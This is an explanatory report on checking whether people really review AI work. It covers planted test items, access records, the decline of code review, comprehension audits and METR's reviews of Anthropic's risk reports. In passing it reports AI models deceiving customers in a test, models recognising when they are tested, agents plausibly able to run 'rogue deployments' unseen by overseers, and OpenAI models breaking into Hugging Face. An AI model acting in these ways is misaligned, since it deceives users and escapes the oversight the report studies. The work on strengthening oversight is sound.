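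The placard was a planted test item, like the weapon images that airport security software inserts into X-rays of real bags. Reviewers of the deception test could get two kinds of planted item. Like the placard, a line of irrelevant text in the middle of a transcript would show whether anyone had got that far. A conversation in which the model subtly misleads a customer about a defective product would also test the reviewer's judgement. The company would have to remove both kinds before calculating the model's deception rate.

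### From missed items to skipped reviews

Planted items also make it possible to estimate how many reviews people skip. An auditor first sits with the reviewers while they work through a batch of transcripts, and finds that they catch 80% of the planted items. In the ordinary queue, with nobody watching, they catch only 50%. If skipped reviews catch nothing and all other reviews are as good as the watched ones, the ordinary rate equals the share of reviews that people really do, multiplied by the watched rate. With *s* for the share skipped, *w* for the watched rate and *q* for the ordinary rate:

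*q* = (1 − *s*) × *w*, so *s* = 1 − *q*/*w* = 1 − 0.5/0.8 = 37.5%

On these assumptions, people did not really carry out three in every eight recorded reviews.

The assumption that the other reviews match the watched ones is doubtful, because people probably take more care when an auditor sits beside them. If a genuine but unwatched review catches 65% of the planted items, the share skipped falls to 1 − 0.5/0.65, or about 23%. In the extreme case, people skip no reviews but read less carefully, so every review catches half of the items. The NRC found that first rounds were rigorous and second rounds looser, which suggests that tired reviewers may well behave like this.

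Skipped reviews may also catch something, particularly if the reviewer copies the verdict of an AI grader. If the grader catches a share *c* of the planted items, the formula becomes:

*s* = (*w* − *q*) / (*w* − *c*)

With a grader that catches 30%, the estimate rises from 37.5% to 60%. If the grader catches 80%, as many as the watched reviewers do, the formula fails and the auditor cannot tell from the catch rate whether people are reading. To avoid this, the auditor can plant only items that the company's grader has already passed as honest, so a reviewer who copies the grader will miss all of them.

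Planting more items also makes the estimates more precise. With 100 in the watched batch and 100 in the ordinary queue, the 95% confidence interval for the first estimate runs from about 24% to 51%. With 20 in each, it runs from about 7% to 68%, which is too wide to support an accusation.

Very different habits can also produce the same average. A team of eight who handle equal numbers of transcripts might catch 50% of the planted items because five reviewers catch 80% and three read nothing. The team would get the same result if all eight skipped three transcripts in eight and caught 80% of the items in the rest, or if all eight read everything but inattentively caught only half. Results for each reviewer would expose the three who read nothing, just as the door records at Seabrook identified seven people. To distinguish skipping from inattentive reading, an auditor also needs to know which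 transcripts each reviewer opened.

A company that wants a low estimate could also ask its reviewers to do badly while the auditor is watching. If they catch only 55% of the planted deceptions while watched and 50% in the ordinary queue, the formula gives a skipped share of 9%, even though the reviewers miss nearly half of the deceptions in both cases. An auditor should therefore publish both catch rates along with the estimate.

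### A record of a transcript review

No existing standard says what an AI company should record when a person reviews transcripts. The following specification combines the door records, the audit trail and the closed audit file:

| Item | How the company records it | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Personal login with a physical security key that the reviewer has to touch | Whether a person was there at login, or only an agent using that person's account |
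| Model version | Copied automatically from the test system, with the version of the test | Whether the review covers the model that the company released |
| Items opened | Server log of every transcript opened, next to the list of those assigned | Whether the reviewer opened everything she signed for |
| Time | Server clock, at each opening and closing | Whether she had time to read |
| Verdict | Her judgement and a short reason, entered before she can see the AI's grade | Whether she committed to a view of her own |
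| Later edits | A new entry with date, author and reason, beside the old one | Whether anyone softened a verdict before release |
| Storage | Linked fingerprints, with the latest sent to an outsider each day | Whether anyone has altered or removed entries since |

The server has to supply the time, because a reviewer can change the clock on a laptop. Without the list of assigned transcripts, a company could present 200 opened transcripts as a complete review when its own plan called for 2,000.

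An auditor would use this record much as the superintendent used the door printout. A reviewer who signs for 100 transcripts in an eight-hour day has just under five minutes for each. If the server log shows that she opened only 40, her signature is false for the other 60. If she opened all 100 within 12 minutes, she spent about seven seconds on each and can't have read them. The comparison works only if reviewers have to use the review tool to read transcripts. If they can download a batch and read it elsewhere, a missing log entry doesn't show that a transcript went unread.

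A record can be complete and accurate even if the reviewer never evaluated the transcripts. She could open each one, leave it on the screen for five minutes, and paste in a verdict and reason written by an AI model. The record would correctly show that she was there, opened the file, and submitted the verdict. The company could log the use of AI tools on her work computer, but she might photograph the screen and use an AI model on her phone. Planting items that the company's own AI grader misses would catch some of this, though she might use a different model that detects them.

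A signature adds little assurance in such a case. In another incident at River Bend, the supervisor of a written examination thought he had lost a technician's completed paper. He copied the examination without permission, filled in the answers himself and lied to the technician to get him to sign a new cover sheet. The examiner who graded it noticed a discrepancy during his normal review. So an auditor who suspects that an AI wrote a verdict has to look beyond the record and ask the reviewer to explain the verdict.

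### Privacy, gaming and cost

Staff may object that such records amount to surveillance. Seabrook's card keys recorded who went where, and the company later used those records to suspend people. A reviewer might reasonably fear that her employer will use reading times to rank her against colleagues, which would also encourage her to rush. But the records cover only what happens inside the review tool, so they are much less intrusive than the screen monitoring needed to track researchers' time. A company could also keep the individual data with an auditor, limit how long anyone stores it, and allow its use only for verifying reviews.

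Staff also need a chance to explain a mismatch before the company punishes them. At Seabrook, the door records implicated four licensed reactor operators, and the company cleared two of them after interviews. A mismatch justifies asking questions, but someone reviewing AI work might also have an innocent explanation, such as reading the material on a colleague's screen.

Gaming is harder to prevent. Once operators know that someone compares the logs with door records, they can walk through every door and inspect nothing. Similarly, reviewers at an AI company could run a script that opens transcripts at a believable pace, or warn each other about planted items. An auditor can respond by planting new items each time without telling the company where they are. Cheating then takes more effort, and a reviewer who has to open every transcript, wait and give a plausible reason may find reading the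 transcripts nearly as easy. This protects better against laziness than against a company determined to deceive, which could employ people to act out reviews.

Still, many people don't try to evade a check even when they could know about it. The NRC told the whole industry how Seabrook's superintendent had caught a man falsifying logs, yet 24 years later, operators at Vogtle logged inspections of areas they hadn't entered. Their case suggests that simple comparisons remain useful, but that the threat of one doesn't deter everyone.

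Another objection is cost. The FDA, which regulates drugs, has acknowledged complaints that broad readings of Part 11, including its audit trail requirement, would greatly raise compliance costs and discourage innovation without much benefit to public health. An AI company could make the same complaint if it had to keep a full record every time an engineer glanced at a model's output. Keeping such records only for the human evaluation steps that a law or the company's own rules require would cost less. In the deception test, those records might cover the random sample of transcripts, the conclusion and the release approval.

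Companies can also reduce the number of required checks. Seabrook's review team recommended dropping inspections it judged excessive, including some of the four-hourly visits to the tank enclosure that operators had been skipping. If five reviewers can properly read 1,200 transcripts in a week at ten minutes each, a rule requiring 1,000 is more likely to produce honest records than one requiring 2,000.

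## Comprehension audits and the decline of code review

Access records can show that a reviewer opened a transcript, but someone has to question her to learn whether she understood it. Bodkin and colleagues propose making this questioning routine and halting a release if the answers are too poor. They start with code review because public records show how human review has changed as AI writes more code.

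In most software projects, programmers submit changes to the code as pull requests. Colleagues read each request, comment on particular lines, and approve or reject it. If they approve it, someone merges it into the shared code. On GitHub, a site that hosts code, anyone can see these steps in public projects.

### Reviews in public AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues collected pull requests from 2,135 repositories (code projects) belonging to 224 organizations that do prominent AI work. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. Each quarter had between 54,000 and 162,000 merged requests. They counted only the reviews and comments made in the first eight weeks after submission, so that older requests did not have more time to collect them than recent ones.

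They detected AI use in three ways. Some tools leave a note in the record of a change, such as "Generated with Claude Code". Some agents submit requests from their own accounts. Other tools work on a branch (a separate line of development) whose name begins with a known prefix such as "codex/". By the second quarter of 2026, about 17% of requests carried at least one of these signs. The true share is higher, because a programmer who pastes in code from a chatbot leaves no such trace.

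| Merged requests | Reviewed by a person, early 2024 | Reviewed by a person, June 2026 | Human comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Human comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 77% | 79% | 3.96 | 1.82 |
| Detected AI use | None detected | 71% | None detected | 1.44 |
| High-volume accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.83 | 0.80 |

Throughout the period, people reviewed close to 80% of the requests without detected AI use. The rate for requests with detected AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of requests. A few busy projects with light review may therefore explain the gap.

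The 42 high-volume accounts each merged at least 300 requests in a single quarter. Bodkin and colleagues picked them by volume alone and did not check whether they used AI. The steep fall in the review rate for these accounts' requests depends on which projects the study includes. In the 332 repositories active in every quarter, people still reviewed 44% of these requests in June 2026, close to the early-2024 rate. Most of the fall therefore comes from projects that were new or less active in 2024. But high-volume accounts' share of merged requests also grew from 5% to 15%, so more code was merged without review even where review habits barely changed. Summed across all three groups, the paper's monthly counts show that people reviewed 76% of merged requests in early 2024 and 69% in the second quarter of 2026.

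Comments per line fell much further than review rates. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 46% as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024 on requests without detected AI use, and 36% as many on requests with it. Bodkin and colleagues call this "suggestive of reduced attention". Their caution is fair, because reviewers can write fewer comments per line and still understand the code as well.

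One reason is that requests have become longer. By the paper's figures, the average reviewed request without detected AI use grew from about 370 changed lines to about 600. Comments per request fell only from about 1.45 to 1.10, so most of the fall in comments per line comes from the extra lines. Some of those lines may not need reading, since the line counts include automatically generated files. But if the rest is ordinary code, reviewers are probably giving each line less attention.

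Automated reviewers may also find small faults before a person looks at the code. According to Osmani's *Agentic Code Review*, GitHub reports that more than one in five reviews on its platform involves an agent. AI-written code may need fewer corrections of spelling and style, and a programmer may have settled the harder questions with the agent before submitting anything. The study also leaves out the summary a reviewer can write at the end. A comment is weak evidence of understanding, because a person can ask for a clearer variable name without knowing what the code does.

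There is still reason to expect that programmers will understand their code less well. Spinellis points out in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that a programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the change is unlikely to work. But when an AI-written change has already passed its automated tests, a reviewer can approve it without understanding it.

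Public projects may also differ from private work at AI companies. Maintainers of public projects often review changes by strangers, while colleagues in a company can talk through a design before anyone writes code. But AI companies get the strongest models first and are under more pressure to move fast. The GitHub figures could therefore overstate or understate the decline inside those companies.

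### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer decline in human review at one ordinary software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its several hundred engineers to use AI to double the number of merged requests per engineer within a year. The company, unnamed in the study, shared records of 802 developers and 196,212 requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

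The engineers reached the target in the tenth month, when the company labelled about 90% of requests as AI-written. By then, the number of requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many requests to review.

The share of requests that people reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share they commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% of requests to 84%. People approved about half of all requests without a comment both before and after the change, but they reviewed fewer of the requests overall, so these silent approvals rose from 56% of human reviews to about 70%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three requests a month but silently approved twice as many requests as before. Reviewers apparently had a fixed amount of time for careful reading, so most of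 the extra requests got a silent approval or no human review.

None of this produced a visible drop in quality. The share of requests that undid an earlier change did not rise. Developers were not disproportionately likely to submit a bug fix in the two weeks after an AI-written request. The study calls the share of requests that engineers merged "essentially flat", although a footnote gives a decline from 91% to 85%. A manager could conclude from these figures that the reviews no longer being done had contributed little.

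He and his colleagues are more cautious, saying that they found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality but can't rule out hidden downsides. The merge rate is a poor measure of quality once automated tools do much of the approving, and people revert a faulty change only after they notice the fault. Customers soon notice when a payment page stops working, but if an error in the deception test's scoring code makes the model look honest, people may never notice it. A flat revert rate is therefore much weaker evidence of quality in safety research than in commercial software.

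Reviewers scrutinized AI-written code when they commented on it. AI-written requests drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. Chen and Stratton also found that reviews were longer and had more comments after firms adopted agents. Human review is declining because people approve a growing share of requests without comment or never see them, and an average of comments per reviewed request would hide much of this decline.

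Some companies forbid human code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the software company StrongDM's instructions to its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." It also describes a debate between people who see human review as the bottleneck that wastes AI's speed and others who want a person to remain accountable at every step.

### Researchers who have stopped reading code

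Staff at the leading AI companies have described similar changes in their own work. Daniel Selsam, who has worked at OpenAI for almost five years, writes in his 2026 *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". In the same passage, which Bodkin and colleagues quote, he says researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take true ownership of model-driven work.

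Selsam's statement is mainly about a different danger. He argues that models are becoming so good at recognizing when people are watching that tests will reveal little about how they would behave otherwise. Clubic's *Ce chercheur chez OpenAI est catégorique*, which relays a Business Insider report, gives his conclusion that slowing AI development will not be enough. He therefore had some reason to make the situation sound bad, but he was describing his own habits, which he knows first-hand.

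Bodkin and colleagues also quote an OpenAI researcher who posts on X as "roon". He wrote that staff have "really no choice" but to ask another copy of the company's Astra model to read what the first one produced. He thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Bodkin and colleagues also quote an anonymous employee in Anthropic's report on AI-driven research, who described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

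Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, presents the change as progress. In July 2026 he published a sequence of steps by which organizations adopt AI, and placed Anthropic "on step 3 and pushing toward 4". Bodkin and colleagues write that people at step 3 manage by exception, intervening only when something seems to need attention. They found no check at step 3 or 4 that anyone understands the code.

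Four people are too few to generalize from, and none of them says that a company skipped a check its rules required. But their accounts agree with the trend in the code review data, and three of them also describe whether people still understand the work, which the data can't show. Measuring understanding requires asking people questions about the work, as Shen and Tamkin did in their experiment with developers learning a new library. According to Osmani, in *comprehension debt*, 52 engineers took part. Those who used AI finished in about the same time as the others but scored 50% on a quiz about the work, compared with 67% for the others.

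### How a comprehension audit works

A comprehension audit is an oral examination on one contribution, a unit of research that a person or team is accountable for. It might be a finished experiment and its conclusions, a new dataset, or a change to how the company trains a model. A contribution can involve any amount of work. The deception test could count as one contribution even if hundreds of agents worked on it, and whoever directed them and accepted their results would have to answer for all of it.

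The auditors ideally come from outside the company. They need to know the field as well as the staff do, and they get the same onboarding as a new technical employee. They then follow the company's experiments, code and upcoming approvals, looking for signs that reviewers are paying less attention, such as a team producing far more while its reviewers comment less. They choose some contributions to audit because of such signs, some because they are important or new, and some at random, so that the results can reveal trends.

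The auditors prepare without telling the team. They read the code, the results and the records of past decisions. They may use AI to navigate this material, but have to understand it themselves before the meeting. If they find good evidence that people engaged with the work, they can drop the audit and explain why in a short report. They can't drop the audit if they drew the contribution at random.

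The team hears about the audit only when the auditors schedule the meeting. The team proposes who should attend, and the auditors can insist on anyone else who did a material part of the work. Bodkin and colleagues say the notice should be too short for the team to make up for missing understanding, but they do not give a number of days. If the meeting does not take place in time, the company must put the contribution on hold until it does, so the team gains nothing by stalling.

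The meeting has a time limit, for example 90 minutes, and resembles a doctoral thesis defence. The auditors ask what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way and how it can fail, and follow up on answers that sound rehearsed. Team members may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or to produce answers. They must say when an answer draws on something they learned after making the contribution, because the audit tests what they understood when they approved the work.

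No single person has to know everything. For each important aspect, at least one member of the team must be able to answer adequately, and the depth of understanding required depends on the subject:

| Depth required | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design; how the software behaves; the process the team followed |
| Familiarity | Key findings; analysis of the results |
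| Limited | The model's inner workings; the root causes of its behaviour |

For the deception test, the team would have to explain in detail how the scenarios work and how the code turns grades into a deception rate. It would also have to show that it had thought carefully about what the rate means. It would not have to explain why the model deceives, since nobody in the field can fully explain that. This makes the standard achievable, but it does not address Selsam's worry, because a team could understand its test perfectly and still not know that the model had recognized it as a test.

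The table also requires less depth on findings than on code. The code in the two agent-written papers ran, but the experts who rejected them objected mainly to flawed reasoning and measurement. Bodkin and colleagues say that errors of scientific judgement do not count as failures of comprehension, so a comprehension audit can't replace a review of whether the work is right. For example, a team that could explain the alarm paper's experiments and reason about its conclusion might pass, even though the conclusion did not follow from six failed statistics.

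The auditors give one of three grades. A team passes if its understanding is adequate in every area examined. It gets a conditional pass for a gap in a less important area, with a deadline for closing it. It fails if it has a critical gap or shows a pattern of poor understanding in an important part of the work.

The team sees a draft of the report and can ask for corrections. The team or its managers can appeal the final result to an audit review board, which could be a regulator, an accrediting body or an internal oversight team. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, because a second examination would give the team more time to study. Any restrictions normally stay in force during the appeal.

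After a failure, the company has to halt the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including for internal use, until the team has closed the gap and the auditors have verified this. After repeated failures, the responsible unit would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw the affected releases. The measures that Chan and colleagues propose don't trigger any such consequences, so a company can publish a worrying figure and carry on as before.

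### A fictional audit

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictional case, drafted by an AI model and edited by them. A team of five has built software that trains a model in many slightly different ways, scores each version and automatically sends the best one to other teams for evaluation. Coding agents wrote about 70% of the software in six weeks. A person reviewed every request to change the code, and all automated tests passed. The auditors chose the project because the team's output had tripled while review comments per line of code had fallen.

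In the meeting, the team leader describes the system well. He explains that a version's score combines its accuracy, its results on older tests and a safety measure. The team chose a single score, he says, so that the software could pick a winner automatically. The auditor asks what happens if a training run stops early. The leader answers that the software would leave that run out of the ranking.

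The auditor asks to see where the code does this. A colleague finds that the software keeps the unfinished run and replaces each missing score with the median from the completed runs. For example, if the completed runs had safety scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, a run that crashed before the safety test would get 0.7, even if its true score would have been 0.2. The crashed run could then win because of a score that was never measured. The auditor asks whether this has ever happened, and the leader does not know.

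The team fails the audit because it passes on design but fails on software. Before the software can send out another version, the team has to find out whether an unfinished run ever won, correct the fault and show that it now understands this part of the code. The auditor found the problem by asking a second question after a good first answer and then looking at the code. A check of the review records would have missed it, since someone had reviewed every request.

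The case favors the method because the fault was in plain view and the auditor happened to ask about it. In a real project with thousands of lines of code, auditors could cover only a small part in 90 minutes, and a team could pass because they asked about the parts it knew.

### How many audits are enough

Companies produce far more contributions than auditors can examine, so the auditors have to work from a sample. Suppose that a share *f* of all contributions would fail. A randomly chosen contribution then passes with probability 1 − *f*. If the results are independent of one another, *n* contributions all pass with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*, and the chance of finding at least one failure is:

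*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

Solving for *n* gives the number of audits needed for a chosen chance of detection:

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *P*) / ln(1 − *f*)

With a failure rate of 10% and a target of 90%, this is ln 0.1 / ln 0.9, or 21.9, so the auditors need 22 audits. Bodkin and colleagues give the results for three failure rates:

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
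|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The main purpose of comprehension audits is to expose a widespread loss of understanding, and a modest number of audits can do this. They offer much less reassurance about any particular piece of work. If a company makes 500 contributions in a quarter and its staff don't understand 50 of them, 22 random audits still have a one-in-ten chance of missing all 50.

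The formula also assumes that auditors recognize every failure they encounter. If they recognize only half, a true failure rate of 10% looks like 5%. The chance of detection with 22 audits then drops from 90% to 68%, and they need 45 audits to get back to 90%.

The chance of finding a failure also depends on how auditors spread their audits across teams. Suppose a company has 20 teams of equal size, and two of them understand none of their work. The failure rate is 10%, so 22 audits drawn at random from the whole company have a 90% chance of finding a failure. If the auditors save time by choosing two teams at random and auditing each 11 times, the chance is only about 19%, because they will probably miss both of the failing teams.

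More audits also create more chances to wrongly fail a team that understands its work. If auditors make this mistake with 2% of such teams, the chance of at least one wrongful failure in 22 audits of them is 36%. Since a failure halts a release, the company needs an appeal process that is quick as well as fair.

### What a trial would cost and show

When Bodkin and colleagues published their proposal in October 2026, they acknowledged that there was no real-world experience with the method and that its grading rules were immature. They cited the oral and practical examinations taken by nuclear plant operators and pilots as existing examples. But those examinations test knowledge of machines that engineers understand well, and the examiners use standards they have refined over many years.

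The paper proposes a pilot at a leading AI company with 22 audits over about three months. Two outside auditors would spend two weeks getting to know the company, then carry out about two audits a week together. They would spend about 1,000 hours in total, or roughly 45 hours per audit, mostly on preparation. Four employees would attend each 90-minute meeting, for a total of 132 hours. Bodkin and colleagues estimate the company's whole effort at about 150 hours, not counting the work of introducing the auditors and giving them access. This is little time for a company with thousands of employees. It may be harder to find auditors who are qualified to work at a leading AI company but would rather examine its staff.

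The pilot would not stop any releases. It would succeed if it met these targets:

- The two auditors, grading separately, agree on at least 90% of their ratings for each subject area and at least 90% of the time on whether there are minor gaps.
- Preparation fits within the planned time in 90% of audits.
- At least 90% of meetings take place within the agreed period.

The pilot would also record how often auditors find gaps, whether signs such as falling comment rates predict them, and what participants think of the process.

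Two auditors could meet the target for agreement by chance. Suppose that nearly all teams do well, and that each auditor ignores the answers and picks 5% of the ratings at random to mark as deficient. Both will give a good rating in 90.25% of cases and a deficient one in 0.25%, so they will agree 90.5% of the time. A better measure would subtract the agreement expected by chance, as Cohen's kappa does.

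None of the targets shows whether an audit can distinguish people who understand their work from people who don't. Bodkin and colleagues concede that if the auditors find no gaps, the staff may understand everything or the audit may not work, and the pilot doesn't show which. The company could test this with a variation on planted test items, secretly sending the auditors some people who had studied a contribution for two days but had no part in it. If the auditors usually passed them, passing would be weak evidence that someone understood the work.

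### Objections

The most obvious way to beat the audit is to cram for it. Bodkin and colleagues reply that the short notice leaves little time to cram, that follow-up questions expose rehearsed answers, and that auditors should look for evidence that the team understood the work when it approved it. The last safeguard is weak because this evidence is mostly documents, and an AI model can write a convincing record of a design decision as easily as it writes the code. An employee can also have a model explain the code and give her a practice examination overnight.

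Cramming is less harmful than it sounds, because someone who has studied the code thoroughly now understands it, although too late for the original approval. The prospect of an audit may also lead people to study their work in advance. If a company makes 400 contributions in a quarter and auditors choose 22 at random, each contribution has a 5.5% chance of selection, but a team responsible for ten of them has a more than 40% chance of at least one audit. That is probably enough to change how a team works if failing an audit really does delay its release.

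Another objection is that the audit could produce scapegoats. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a system they could not understand or control. A company might push its staff to approve more AI-written work than anyone can follow and then blame them for failing an audit. Bodkin and colleagues answer that the audit tests only what the team could reasonably know, holds the team responsible as a group, and must not affect anyone's performance review or career.

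A written rule can prevent formal punishment, but in a team of three, everyone will remember whose answer delayed the release. The proposal also relies on two conflicting ideas. It cites the experiments by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable checked a machine's work more carefully, but it promises that nobody will suffer personally for a failure. It can have both only if the consequences fall on the unit and its managers, who decide how much work each person has to approve. Making an executive responsible for the remedy, as the paper proposes, therefore protects staff better than the promise of a blameless meeting.

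Some people also doubt that human understanding is necessary if automated reviewers work well. The flat revert rates at the company that doubled its output give this view some support. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate, so people should keep responsibility until someone makes a strong case that the work is safe without them. That is the right burden of proof for work that a release decision depends on, because a mistake there may not show up until the model is in use. The argument is less persuasive for routine code whose faults soon become obvious, and auditing such code would waste scarce expertise.

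The most serious objection is that the auditors may depend on the company they examine. There are only a few leading AI companies, so an auditing firm can't easily afford to lose one as a client. Even an unpaid auditor needs the company's continued permission to see its data and models. A failing grade could delay a product worth billions of dollars, and the company might not invite back the auditors who gave it.

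Bodkin and colleagues propose a ban on conflicts of interest, a board to oversee the auditors and, as the strongest protection, mandatory audits by a firm that the company does not choose. They admit that the independence of today's auditors is in doubt while audits are voluntary. The board would help only if the company didn't control it, so an internal oversight team, which the paper allows as a fallback, would not help. A voluntary pilot could still show whether the method works, because nothing would depend on the grades. Once a grade can stop a release, the company should have no say in who gives it. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but neither promise includes testing whether staff understand the work.

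## METR's reviews of Anthropic, and auditors placed inside companies

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models and assesses the dangers of developing them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its published evaluations, starting with GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, and shows that the developers took part in most of them. METR accepts no payment for this work, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free access to their models.

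Since October 2025, METR has also reviewed documents in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little danger. The first was a pilot report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model would act on its own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. METR found several of the supporting claims weak, and it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

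### The staff survey behind the February risk report

METR's next review, published on 8 May 2026, dealt with a question that Anthropic had left to human judgement. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field, because the model could not fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. AI research is the field the company understands best, so Anthropic treated the model's failure there as a sign that other fields were safe too. The argument rested mainly on the survey of 16 employees reported in the model's system card, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

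Anthropic gave METR the survey questions. The most important was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would both have chosen that answer. If all 16 respondents had thought the chance was 45%, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold.

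METR also thought it plausible that the survey's wording led some employees to understate what the model could do. Staff read in the title and opening sentence that the survey would help to rule in or out ASL-4, a stricter level in Anthropic's safety framework. A label on the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

Sixteen people are also a small sample. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers had believed that the model met the threshold, a random group of 16 would have had a 19% chance of including none of them. METR considered this a minor issue. It was more concerned about whether staff can answer such questions accurately, because its controlled trials of how AI affects developers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's estimates of AI's effect on their own work.

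Five of the 16 participants did not give the reassuring answer at first. Anthropic sent them direct messages and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote in the risk report that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never answered the question directly, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. The follow-up had raised the number of reassuring answers from 11 to 15, but readers of the risk report would have assumed it was 16.

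Anthropic sensibly asked the five what they had meant, but because it asked only them, it could correct mistakes in just one direction. If other employees had ticked "unlikely" because they had too high a threshold in mind, nobody would have found out. METR added that people may feel more pressure to play down a risk in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

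Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, and people only chose the direction of research, research would not be fully automated. But METR pointed out that this could still speed up AI progress enormously and so bring about the dangers that Anthropic was trying to rule out.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of science. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the risk report. So Anthropic seems to have reached the right conclusion, but its staff survey did little to establish it.

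METR expected Anthropic to correct its risk report by stating that one survey respondent had never directly answered and by describing the improvements to the model's software as "modest", as the survey had. METR published one review of the report as it stood on 27 April and another that assumed these corrections and dropped the two criticisms they addressed. Both reviews included METR's other objections. For future surveys, METR recommended more respondents, neutral wording, an answer option such as "<1% chance", and a description of how long each person had used the model.

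### What a reviewer of documents cannot confirm

METR's document review was useful because it showed that the survey proved less than Anthropic claimed. Checking whether the survey took place as Anthropic described would have required other evidence: the 16 completed forms, the direct messages, and private conversations with at least the five people whose answers changed. METR's account of its process mentions no interviews with respondents. The miscounted answer became known only because Anthropic disclosed it in correspondence.

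A risk report on the deception test might state that five people read 2,000 transcripts and found two where the model misled a customer. An outside reviewer could confirm that this supports a rate of about one in a thousand, and might object that the sample is too small to find rarer failures. But the company could have written the same sentence if its staff had read 200 transcripts and an AI the rest.

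A review of documents may also come too late to influence a model's release. METR began this one on 6 March, when the public was already using Opus 4.6, and published it nine weeks later. It could still improve the next risk report.

### From documents to internal data

METR saw more of the companies' own work for its *Frontier Risk Report*, which it published on 19 May, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and the assessment covered the month from 16 February. METR tested the companies' most capable internal models and received non-public information, for example about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the main conclusion was that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge. If that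 is right, agents could escape the notice of the people supposed to supervise them, but the conclusion does not show outsiders how much checking those people did. METR also stated, in the executive summary of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, that the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

In the summer, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI gave them two days on site at first and six in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Because they had so much material, they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they considered "significantly worse" than those of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote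 that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. If three people each read 100 transcripts a day for six days, they would read only 1,800. Outside investigators, like the company they are investigating, can therefore have more material than they can read, and anyone who relies on an audit should ask how much of the evidence a person read.

An outsider's request for records can also expose a failure before the outsider has read anything. In July, Anthropic searched its transcripts and found three break-ins. It later explained that the AI agents it had relied on for the search had missed some transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. The company found these transcripts in August because it had to assemble a complete set to share with METR. They contained a fourth break-in, the oldest of the four, which happened in January 2026 and involved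 an early version of Opus 4.6.

### Eleven weeks of data from Anthropic

From mid-August to late October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It received internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed employees. It published its findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

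METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In interviews and informal Slack polls, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, on average.

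METR had distrusted this kind of self-estimate in May, and 12 may be far too high, but this time it could compare the estimates with a trend in benchmark scores. The two figures also don't contradict each other, because experiments still need computing time however fast people work. If the estimate is even roughly right, human review would be hard to sustain, because a researcher who used to spend an hour a day checking her results, and who now produces 12 times as many, would need 12 hours a day to check them with the same care.

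The Indian Express also reports that people remain in control of the research and that much of the acceleration comes from them using AI as an assistant. Neither claim shows whether anyone examines the results, and the press accounts give no figure for time spent on review.

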